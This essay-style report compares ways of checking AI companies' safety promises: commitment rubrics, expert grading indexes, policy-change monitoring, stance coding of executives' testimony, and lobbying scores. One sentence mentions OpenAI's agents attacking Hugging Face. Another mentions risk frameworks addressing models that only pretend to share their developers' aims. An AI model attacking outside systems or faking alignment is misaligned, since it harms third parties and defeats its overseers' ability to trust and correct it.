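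The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The text did not say what a company had to do to keep them, so Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani had to work that out for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 companies on every one.

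A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers read each company's main policies and technical reports, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, and they ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

One commitment was to protect model weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It became three indicators: a company should keep the weights "in an appropriately secure environment", run a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limit access to people "whose job function requires it". Anthropic got the first two points because it had described security controls meant to protect its weights, and its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider-risk programme.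 The policy also described tools for managing access, but did not specifically say that Anthropic restricted access to the weights, so the company missed the third point and scored two out of three, or 67%.

Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four researchers discussed the other 117 until they settled on an answer. Some of that agreement must have been luck, because two people answering yes-or-no questions will often give the same answer by chance. If each scorer awarded points about 53% of the time, as the final scores did, they would agree by chance on

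0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50,

or half of the scores. Their real agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfection. Vague wording caused much of the trouble. The commitments ask companies to protect children, for example, without saying from what or how.

### The scores

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the study's summary gives an average of 17% and lists 11 companies at zero. One of the 11 is Palantir, but the study's tables give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%, still the lowest of any area.

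Small gaps between companies mean little, because the two scorers at first disagreed on about seven indicators per company. Only two indicators separate OpenAI from Google. The ranking also depends on how the indicators are weighted. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outsiders have two, so a simple count gives reporting more than three times as much weight. If all eight commitments count equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

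Larger gaps are more informative. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership could earn a company up to two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Wang and colleagues also found that the July 2023 signatories scored much higher than the September signatories, and suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

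### What a zero means, and what a one means

A company that scored zero may have broken its promise, kept it without telling anyone, or described its work in a document that the researchers did not find. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason to say little about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account would help thieves. A zero on weight security is therefore weak evidence that a company was careless. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

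A score of one can also mislead. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images, which helps explain that commitment's 92% average. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

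All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models could do, which they would surely have done without a promise, since they sell the models on their capabilities. The score measures whether a company's conduct matches the commitment, so it cannot show whether the commitment changed that conduct.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show when a company weakens a promise. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of insiders that its security had to withstand, but it would presumably have kept its point for having an insider programme.

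### Seven experts and a report card

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' safety more broadly, including behavior they made no promises about. Its Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators concern promises, such as the Seoul commitments. Others cover how models perform on safety tests, how companies treat whistleblowers, and whether they have a plan for controlling AI that is more capable than people.

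The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. They used press investigations as well as company documents so that they could count conduct a company would not want to publicize. In April they sent each company 35 questions about things that companies seldom publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

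The staff then sent the evidence to seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Reviewers graded companies in the domains they knew about, against a fixed standard rather than against one another. Each domain score was the average of the reviewers' grades, with an A counted as 4 and an F as 0, and a company's overall score was the average of its six domain scores.

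Reviewers can decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, so two who agree on every fact about a company can still grade it differently. In an invented example, a company earns a 4 for an excellent whistleblowing policy and a 1 for a legal structure that does little to put safety ahead of profit. A reviewer who gives the policy three-quarters of the weight arrives at 3.25, a B, while one who gives the structure three-quarters arrives at 1.75, a C-. This freedom lets an expert ignore an impressive document that changes nothing, which they couldn't do under a yes-or-no rubric. But the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

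| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
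| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The letters are cruder than the scores. The institute appears to round down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. (One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+, which its 2.28 would earn only with rounding up.)

The five companies that answered the survey also ranked in the top five. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it. But the answers also gave reviewers evidence they could not get for the other four, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it cannot check what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

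Reviewers also had to decide how to treat missing evidence. Some found almost nothing to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. In the domain on safety frameworks, companies without a framework got a little credit for having signed safety commitments. Z.ai and Mistral may therefore have received slight credit for the Seoul promise to publish a framework, though neither had kept it.

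### How OpenAI got both 83% and a C

The two methods rank the leading companies similarly, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top and Meta some way behind. The scores look so different because the methods apply different standards. Wang and colleagues gave points for the least that could reasonably count as keeping a promise, and the promises were modest. The institute's reviewers asked whether a company's precautions were good enough for the dangers. OpenAI could therefore have kept most of its promises and still be badly prepared.

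The similar rankings offer limited reassurance because both methods reward companies for publishing documents, so a careful company that published nothing would do badly on both. Weight security, the area with the least evidence under the rubric, is not among the index's indicators because the Future of Life Institute concluded that companies disclose too little to grade it.

### Companies that give their models away

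Mistral lets anyone download the weights of many of its models, so it has grounds to object to tests designed for companies that keep theirs secret. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot cut off a dangerous user or stop people from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. One of the index's indicators covers that kind of retraining.

Meta could make a similar complaint about the rubric. The company scored zero for protecting weights, though the commitment covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights and anyone could already download its leading models. Meta still had to protect its models before releasing them, but the scoring took less account of its business than of Anthropic's. Anthropic got full marks for labelling images because it didn't produce any.

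Publishing weights also benefits safety, because outsiders can examine the model directly instead of relying on the developer's description. Companies get some credit for this in the index, which counts access to models as one way to support outside research.

However, open weights explain only part of Mistral's F. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release models that anyone can download, and both scored higher. Mistral could have published a safety framework, set up a whistleblowing policy and answered the survey without changing how it releases its models. If people can easily remove a model's safeguards, a safety index ought to count that danger, even when it follows from a business model with other merits.

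### Watching for changes

Rubrics and panels show where companies stood on one date, while The Midas Project tries to track them continuously. Its Seoul Tracker, launched in February 2025 as the deadline for the Seoul commitments passed, rates each company by comparing its published policy with the text of the promise. In its announcement, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". This presumably means that each had missed at least one part, so the test is strict.

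METR counted Meta and xAI among the companies that did publish frameworks. This is compatible with the Midas Project's finding, because METR was listing the policies that existed and the Midas Project was judging whether they were good enough. In its tracker, the Midas Project did credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific severe risks, including biological weapons and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

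The group's other tool, Watchtower, logs changes to AI companies' policies. Such a log needs dated copies of the pages it covers. Software can compare each new copy with the last and mark the words added or removed. A person then has to decide whether the change matters and, ideally, ask the company about it.

That last step is the hard one, as a case from early 2025 shows. The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its White House commitments from its transparency hub, including promises to share information about managing risks and to research bias. Its promises about AI-generated sexual images stayed up, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic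 co-founder, said the company still intended to honour the deleted commitments. Deleting a promise from a website shows only that a company has stopped advertising it, not that the company has abandoned it. The discovery was still useful because it led a co-founder to repeat the commitments in public.

Automated logs also record many trivial changes. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial service, tracks 9,467 provisions across 59 AI platforms. In autumn 2026 it logged that the coding software company Cursor had changed the date on its privacy policy from 29 September to 11 October, and rated the change "medium" importance. Someone looking for the removal of a pause pledge would have to read past many similar entries.

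Researchers have to test a product repeatedly to detect when a company changes its conduct but not its policies, because the change would not appear in a log of documents. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks over time which topics AI models refuse to write about. The researchers used more than 400 social issues to test OpenAI's moderation tool and several models, including GPT-4.1. This method works for refusals because anyone can send a model a question, but it would not work for most promises in safety frameworks, which concern what a company does before it releases a model.

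### How The OpenAI Files gathered evidence

In June 2025 two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of evidence about the company. It draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). In The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025), Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called it "an archival project" that sets OpenAI's early vision beside its later behaviour and lets readers draw their own conclusions.

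This method can uncover practices that the others miss. The former employees described agreements that restricted what they could say about the company, and threats to take away equity they had already earned. No company would list those in a transparency report, and the White House rubric would have excluded the former employees' testimony even if the rubric had covered the subject.

The collection has no fixed list of questions, and the watchdogs did not gather the same evidence about OpenAI's rivals, so it can establish that something happened but not whether OpenAI is worse than other companies. It describes itself as a collection of "documented concerns" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), so it was unlikely to give much space to promises that OpenAI had kept.

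### Repeatability, cost, speed and gaming

| Method | Could someone else repeat it? | Work involved | Speed | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House rubric | Mostly; every final score has a published reason | 960 initial judgements, then discussion of 117 disagreements | Evidence ended in December 2024; results came out in 2025 | Publish a sentence that meets the criterion |
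| Expert panel | Partly; the evidence is public but reviewers' weights are not | Evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, every edition | Twice a year | Answer the survey and sign public statements |
| Page monitoring | Yes for finding a change, less so for judging it | Little for each page, but it never ends | Days | Write vague policies from the start |
| *The OpenAI Files* | Readers can check the sources, but another team might choose different ones | More than 200 sources on one company | Occasional | Keep former staff from talking |

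Speed matters because a grade can be out of date by the time it is published. The index came out in July 2026 but only covered evidence up to 3 June, so OpenAI's C grade doesn't reflect its agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer.

The rubric is the easiest to repeat and probably also the easiest to game. One more sentence about access to its model weights would have given Anthropic 25 points and a tie with OpenAI for first place. Wang and colleagues consider it fair that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. They are right if the new sentence is true, because the public has learned something, but there is no way to tell from the rubric whether it is true.

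Expert reviewers are harder to fool with an empty statement, since they can judge that it means nothing. But because grades depend on that judgement, a company with a bad one cannot work out exactly what would have earned a better one. Page monitoring has a different weakness, since it catches only companies that once wrote something definite.

These methods work best together. A page log can show that a promise has changed, a rubric can show whether other companies still make it, and reviewers can judge how much the change matters. These methods can't show whether a company is keeping a promise in private, so their results would be most useful to an auditor with access to the company's internal information who could investigate the unanswered questions.

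### Scorers who also campaign

Several people and groups that grade AI companies also campaign for stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute does both, and one of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, the advocacy group that criticised Anthropic's draft bill. Another reviewer, David Krueger, calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the page that presents the grades. The Midas Project's *Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable* describes a group that investigates AI companies and works to make the technology benefit everybody.

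The institute answers that its reviewers are independent experts, whom it chose for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. That is a reasonable defence against concerns about financial bias, but the reviewers may still have opinions about AI risk. People who have studied it for years usually do, so excluding everyone with opinions would probably exclude the experts.

One hostile reviewer could not change a company's average much. If seven people grade a domain and one marks a company a full letter too low, its average falls by about 0.14 points. With three graders, it falls by about 0.33. A bias of that size could change a letter grade or put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, but it could not close the gap of more than two points between Mistral and Anthropic. Averaging does not offset a view that most of the panel shares, however.

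This criticism applies better to the choice of indicators. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could take great care with its models and still think such a ban unwise. Marking the company down for not endorsing the statement mixes a judgement about safety with a judgement about policy.

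*The OpenAI Files* faced a different suspicion, that one of OpenAI's rivals was paying for the attack. The watchdogs behind it told The Verge that they had received no funding, editorial direction or other support from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic or any other competitor. OpenAI declined to comment. Their denial addresses the question of money, but it does not show that they chose their evidence fairly. Johnston said he wanted readers to reach their own conclusions, yet the press release launching the collection accused Altman of lying to his board and called on OpenAI to keep its limits on investors' profits.

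Academics have interests to declare too. The paper discloses that Klyman went on to work in government after finishing the White House study and that Bommasani has been involved in the European Union's codes of practice for AI. The four researchers also released the reason and the source for each of their 480 scores, which is a better safeguard because a company that thinks they were unfair can point to the score it disputes. The Future of Life Institute could do something similar by publishing its reviewers' grades without their names.

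## Checking statements against each other and against lobbying

The scoring methods above compare companies with their promises. They can't settle whether Altman contradicted himself, because that requires comparing what two statements mean. Stance coding is a careful way to do this, in which coders follow written rules to sort statements into defined policy positions, so that a reader who likes Altman and one who doesn't should reach the same result.

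### What to record about each statement

For a statement about AI rules, a coder needs to write down five things:

- **The rule proposed**, such as a licence for a company, approval of each model, a safety test, a published report or no new rule at all
- **The systems covered**, which might be all AI or only models above some level of capability
- **The trigger**, meaning the event or condition that brings the rule into play, such as starting a training run or releasing a model
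- **The enforcer**, such as a federal agency, a state, a court, the industry itself or nobody
- **The firmness**, from "must" through "should consider" to a mere lack of objection

Recording a statement without its conditions can make conduct seem to conflict with it when it doesn't. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to pause frontier development. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, they meant a pause in which well-funded companies in several countries, including China, all stopped at once on terms that others could verify. A leader who says this can keep training models without contradicting it. The conditions are so demanding that almost no conduct could conflict with the statement, which is a good reason not to give the speaker much credit for it.

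Coders also need transcripts, because journalists often use "licence" and "approval" interchangeably. Stanciuc's account of Altman's June 2026 visit to Congress, for example, uses "mandatory licence" for the pre-release approval that Altman opposed. A coder relying on that account would record Altman as an opponent of licensing and conclude that he had flatly contradicted what he said in 2023.

Once the coder has filled in the five elements for both statements, the question is whether one person could hold both at once. Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025), in *Misleading through Inconsistency*, built a test for political statements on nearly the same question, and assumed that one speaker had said both things on the same day. They distinguish three kinds of inconsistency:

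- In a surface contradiction, both statements cannot be true. A party that supports the yellow party cannot also refuse ever to work with it.
- In a factual inconsistency, both could be true, but knowledge of the world makes them hard to combine. A government that promises generous benefits and lower taxes for everyone might borrow the difference, though it probably can't for long.
- In a value inconsistency, the statements pull in opposite directions. A politician might vote for stronger data privacy while working to introduce very precise targeted advertising.

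The same-day assumption is unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge, but it helps coders record a conflict separately from the reason for it. Germany's Greens opposed sending weapons to war zones, then backed arming Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. The two positions conflict, and the invasion explains the change. Coders who consider the invasion first may never record the conflict, but if they ignore it altogether, they will treat a reasonable change as hypocrisy.

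### Altman's licence and Cruz's approval process

The table codes Altman's 2023 proposal, in its spoken and written versions, and his 2025 answer to Cruz.

| Element | May 2023, spoken | May 2023, written | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Licences that an agency can withdraw; safety tests for each model | "Licensing or registration", with testing | Rejects government "prior approval" |
| Systems covered | Efforts above a certain scale of capabilities | Models above a "crucial threshold" | "AI", with no threshold |
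| Trigger | Reaching that scale; release, for the tests | Developing or releasing such a model | Release, by implication |
| Enforcer | A new agency | The government, with no agency named | The government, with no agency named |
| Firmness | Firm, and his own idea | Tentative: the government "should consider" it | Firm, but in reply to Cruz's wording |

Every element except the enforcer differs in some important way, and the statements can be read as compatible. On this reading, Altman rejected something in 2025 that he had never proposed. A city licenses restaurants and can close a dirty one, but no official tastes each dish before it is served. Someone could similarly want to license the few companies building the most powerful AI and still think it disastrous for officials to clear every AI product. Cruz asked about a "heavy handed" process and mentioned no threshold, whereas Altman had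 insisted on one in 2023.

On the other reading, Altman's proposal amounts to prior approval, at least for the most powerful models. He also told Senator Kennedy that each model should pass safety tests before release and that the agency should make sure companies complied. If a developer would lose its licence for releasing a model that had failed, it needs to satisfy the agency before it releases anything. Altman's written testimony supports this reading because it attaches the licence to the "development and release of AI models" and not to the company.

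Altman's written proposal to license models was tentative, and it would have accepted registration instead. He spoke firmly about licensing companies' efforts, but he never said firmly that the government must clear each model. These statements therefore do not contradict his 2025 answer on their face.

Altman's statements are better described as a large value inconsistency. In 2023 he asked Congress to create a power that could stop an AI company, and in 2025 he warned Congress against creating one. At the second hearing, he didn't say that he still wanted the milder version, and he told Cantwell that the industry didn't need a federal agency's help even to develop standards. It is fair to say that he reversed direction, but saying that he contradicted himself slightly overstates the case. A senator could settle the remaining doubt by asking Altman whether he still wants an agency that could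 take away OpenAI's licence. If he said no, his 2023 and 2025 positions could no longer be read as compatible.

### How often two coders agree

Other people might code that pair differently, so a study needs at least two coders who work separately. Studies usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

Take an invented study of 100 pairs of statements. Both coders see a conflict in 20 pairs, neither sees one in 60, and each coder alone sees a conflict in another 10. They agree on 80 pairs, or 0.80. Each coder found conflicts in 30% of the pairs, so if they had scattered their verdicts at random at that rate, they would have agreed on

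0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The coders' agreement was just over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The two scorers of the White House commitments did about as well, with 75.6% agreement, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.51.

Agreement of 80% overstates how reliably the coders identify conflicts, because most of it comes from pairs where neither saw one. At least one coder saw a conflict in 40 pairs, and they agreed on only 20 of those. If they published all 40 as reversals, half of their accusations would rest on one person's opinion. The problem gets worse when conflicts are rare. Suppose both coders see a conflict in 5 pairs, neither does in 85, and each alone sees 5 more. They would agree on 90% of pairs, but kappa would fall to 0.44.

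Sagimbayeva and colleagues had at least five people judge whether each of 698 pairs of statements was consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. Most of the pairs came from German and Swiss sites that help voters choose a party. Agreement among the judges was 0.507 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two coders. The researchers accidentally showed some people the same pairs more than once, and those people often changed their answers, most commonly about the kind of inconsistency.

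Coding the five elements separately would probably help. Two people who disagree about whether Altman reversed himself may find that they disagree only about whether a licensed "effort" means a company or a model. They can then check whether he said which he meant.

### What researchers have coded so far

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the closest thing to a coded study of AI executives' testimony. It covers about 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI that the Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including those where Altman, Amodei and Smith testified. Leach divided the testimony into passages of about three lines and grouped them by theme. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it for the sake of American values.

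Leach found that senators often repeated the industry's claims without its qualifications, which can make the claims seem firmer than they were. Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped its tools would "one day" help with problems such as curing cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Senators probably drop hedges about licensing too.

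The study also shows what coding by theme can miss. Leach concludes that Altman was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI's development or limit the power of the companies building it. But at the same hearing, Altman asked for an agency that could take away a company's licence. He may not have meant it, and it might not have slowed anyone down, but a coder required to record each proposed rule could not have left it out. Leach also coded alone, so there are no second coder's results to compare with his.

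Leach also points out that industry witnesses called AI both unstoppable and fragile enough for regulation to stall it. This is a good example of a factual inconsistency, but only across the industry as a whole. Nvidia's chief scientist said the genie was out of the bottle, while IBM's Montgomery worried about hindering innovation, and disagreeing with each other doesn't make either of them a hypocrite.

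Other researchers have studied what companies and the public submit to governments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) is about how public comments bring evidence to regulators, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Carvão, Jeloka and Yashiro of the tech industry, civil society and the federal AI Action Plan. These studies are useful background, but they don't examine whether a speaker has changed position. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study that codes AI executives' statements over several years and counts the conflicts.

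Claims that one executive is less consistent than another rest on hand-picked quotations, often chosen because they clashed. A proper study would choose its statements first, for example by taking every hearing and consultation response since 2023, and then look for conflicts. It might well find fewer than critics expect. Sagimbayeva and colleagues began by searching the web for reports of German parties contradicting themselves, and found the work slow and real examples fairly rare.

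### Asking a model to look for contradictions

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as statements are added. 500 statements make 124,750 pairs. Sorting the statements into 20 equal topics and comparing only within each topic cuts that to 6,000, which is still a lot of reading. Language models are an obvious way to make the comparisons, and researchers have tested them on similar tasks.

Sagimbayeva and colleagues found that the language models they tested were about as good as one person at recognising inconsistent pairs of political statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 0.633, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 0.619 and individual people 0.617. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable score was about 0.786, because the people who set the right answers disagreed among themselves. Models and people were both much worse at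 identifying the kind of inconsistency.

Models had similar trouble detecting documents that contradict themselves. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested this on a set of documents, some of which contained a single sentence that contradicted the rest. A model labelled "G4o", presumably OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right about 74% of the time. It caught 79% of the contradictory documents but also wrongly flagged 30% of the consistent ones.

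That false-alarm rate would be too high for a search through executives' statements. Suppose that 60 of the 6,000 pairs really conflict and that the same error rates apply. The model would find 47 of them but would also flag about 1,764 pairs that don't conflict, so fewer than 3% of the flagged pairs would be real conflicts.

There are better methods for finding contradictions. *LegalWiz* (2025) compares several on legal documents. A simple classifier, which only judges whether one sentence rules out another, caught 82% of the self-contradictions, but nearly two-thirds of the contradictions it reported were not real. Combining it with a language model's judgement raised accuracy to 92%. *CLASH* (2026) describes a two-stage method for finding contradictions across collections of policy documents, which is closer to what a study of executives would need.

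The models in the political test date from 2024, and today's are far more capable, so they would probably score at least this well. But when conflicts are rare, even a very good model produces many false alarms. One that found all 60 real conflicts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other pairs would still produce 59 false alarms. Two people could check those 119 pairs in a few days, and they should do so before accusing anyone, because a false accusation would damage the accuser's credibility more than a missed reversal would.

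### How InfluenceMap scores lobbying

Comparing statements with each other only tests what executives say in public. To see whether a company asks lawmakers for the same things, critics need to check its statements against its lobbying. Climate campaigners and investors have had a developed way of doing this since 2015. A think tank called InfluenceMap runs a database, LobbyMap, that by September 2024 covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* explains how the scoring works:

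1. Researchers collect public evidence of what a company wants from climate policy. They use its website and social media, its chief executive's statements, its financial filings, press reports and its comments to regulators, some of which they get through freedom of information requests.
2. They score each item from +2, for strong support, to −2, for opposition. The yardstick is either the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, or a government's own proposal.
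3. They place the item in a grid, with policy topics down the side and types of source along the top. Comments to regulators and executives' statements carry the most weight, specific policies count for more than general sentiments, and recent evidence counts for more than old.
4. They combine the grid into a score from 0 to 100 for the company's own lobbying.
5. They work out a separate score for the industry associations it belongs to. An association counts for more if the company has a seat on its board, and for less if the company has publicly disagreed with it.

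Both scores count toward a grade from A+ to F. Another score, for intensity, measures how much a company lobbies, regardless of which side it takes.

The scale handles half-hearted support well. A company that says it backs a policy but asks for conditions that would seriously weaken it gets −1. Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047, which offered support only if legislators amended the bill, would probably score −1. Amodei's August letter, which said the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, would score +1. Averaging the two scores gives zero, the same as for a company whose position was always unclear, so a study of changing positions would need to keep the date of each score.

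Scientists broadly agree about what would limit global warming, but AI policy has no equivalent of the IPCC and no such agreement on whether licensing would make AI safer. Scoring companies on their support for licensing would therefore mostly measure whether they agreed with the scorer. It is fairer to judge a company against its own statements. LobbyMap's grid would suit this because a row can show, for example, that a chief executive's speeches scored +2 on a topic while the company's comments to regulators scored −1. The three-point gap matters more here than the average.

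InfluenceMap's method has two limits that would also apply to AI. It leaves out private meetings and other lobbying that never becomes public, and it isn't meant to measure whether a company changed a particular law.

### What the companies wanted from five laws

The Future of Life Institute has compiled a table of companies' positions on the main AI safety laws, but it doesn't score them in this way. The table covers the EU's AI Act; California's SB 1047 and SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident; and Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits.

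| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None recorded | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | None recorded | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Lobbied to weaken it | Opposed | Unclear | None recorded | Endorsed |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed "high-risk" status for general-purpose models | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed |
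| Meta | Lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed through affiliated groups | Trade group opposed |
| xAI | No public stance | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

An empty entry may only mean that the institute found nothing. For example, the institute lists no position for Anthropic on New York's RAISE Act, but Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the company had helped to pass it.

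The best evidence of a gap between OpenAI's words and its lobbying comes from 2023. In May, Altman asked senators to require licenses for the most capable models. That same year, OpenAI lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, according to a *Time* report that the Future of Life Institute cites. OpenAI argued that foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products run on, should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a particular use. It counted GPT-4, then its best model, among these.

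Altman's testimony in Washington and OpenAI's argument in Brussels clash in principle, although the two positions are technically compatible. Altman never put a number on his threshold, so he could say that GPT-4 fell below it and that he wanted licences only for something more powerful. But in Washington he wanted the government to regulate powerful models themselves, whatever people used them for. Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, wanted rules for "specific use cases, not regulating the technology itself", as quoted by Leach. OpenAI's argument in Brussels was much closer to her position than to Altman's.

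This pair of positions is more damaging than the famous pair from 2023 and 2025, because the same company told Washington and Brussels different things in the same year. Two years, a change of government and a great deal of AI progress separate Altman's hearings, and any of these might excuse a change of mind.

Altman had also asked the Senate for independent audits. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, partly because it thought requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. OpenAI could reply that it wanted a federal rule instead of a state one, and a patchwork of state laws is a real burden. But a federal audit would take as much engineering time as the same audit under California law, so the objection about innovation applies to Altman's own proposal too.

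A company's position is hard to code when the company avoids stating it, as OpenAI did with SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill, but the evidence sheet they worked from lists "No public stance". The same sheet quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged Newsom to align California with federal and global frameworks instead of adding state requirements. The letter stops short of opposing the bill but shows more resistance than "No public stance" suggests, and would probably score −1 on InfluenceMap's scale.

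**Anthropic on state laws.** Earlier in 2025, Anthropic opposed federal efforts to override state laws. When it later endorsed SB 53, it said federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. The Future of Life Institute describes this as a departure from the company's earlier position. But one person could consistently hold both views, since someone can prefer a good federal law, want state laws until there is one, and object to a ban on state laws that puts nothing in their place. Amodei said roughly that in June 2025.

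Google has opposed the more recent bills mostly through trade associations. TechNet opposed SB 53, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta both belong, opposed SB 315. Companies join these groups partly to get lobbying done, so a group's positions should count when assessing its members, even though it would be unfair to treat its every word as theirs. InfluenceMap sensibly counts the association's position, weights it by how closely the company is involved, and reduces the weight if the company publicly disagrees. The Future of Life Institute records no such disagreement from Google or Meta.

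### Following the money

Political donations are harder to dismiss than speeches because they cost money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz founded a super PAC called Leading the Future, which raised more than $125 million after mid-2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the PAC had spent almost $16 million by May 2026 on candidates from both parties who want a national framework for AI. The PAC aims to fight "burdensome regulation" and counts mandatory safety testing before release as an example.

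Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group opposing Leading the Future that supports AI guardrails and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. The donation matches Anthropic's public statements, though it is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised.

OpenAI's case is more complicated because the company says it does not directly fund any super PAC. It would be wrong to code Brockman's donations as OpenAI's, but it is fair to compare them with his own public statements. In 2023 he, Altman and Sutskever called for an international body that could audit the most powerful AI projects and restrict deployment. He could say that the super PAC only wants to protect developers of less powerful systems, whom the 2023 proposal would also have left alone. But a super PAC that opposes mandatory testing before release opposes one of the main things such a body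 would do.

The conflict sharpened in September 2026, when Lehane asked Congress to require evaluations before deployment. If Leading the Future has kept to its aims, OpenAI's president has helped pay for a campaign against something his own company wants. Perhaps he has changed his mind since the spring. Super PACs must disclose their donors, so reporters can check whether he gave more after September.

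Donations are still imprecise evidence of a donor's views on AI. A candidate also has positions on taxes, immigration and many other issues, and a donor may care more about those. A political fund's stated purpose is more informative to a coder than the list of people it supports.

### "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior"

One of the main findings of the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index was that public messaging by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute concluded that stated commitments were therefore "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The evidence differs by company, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

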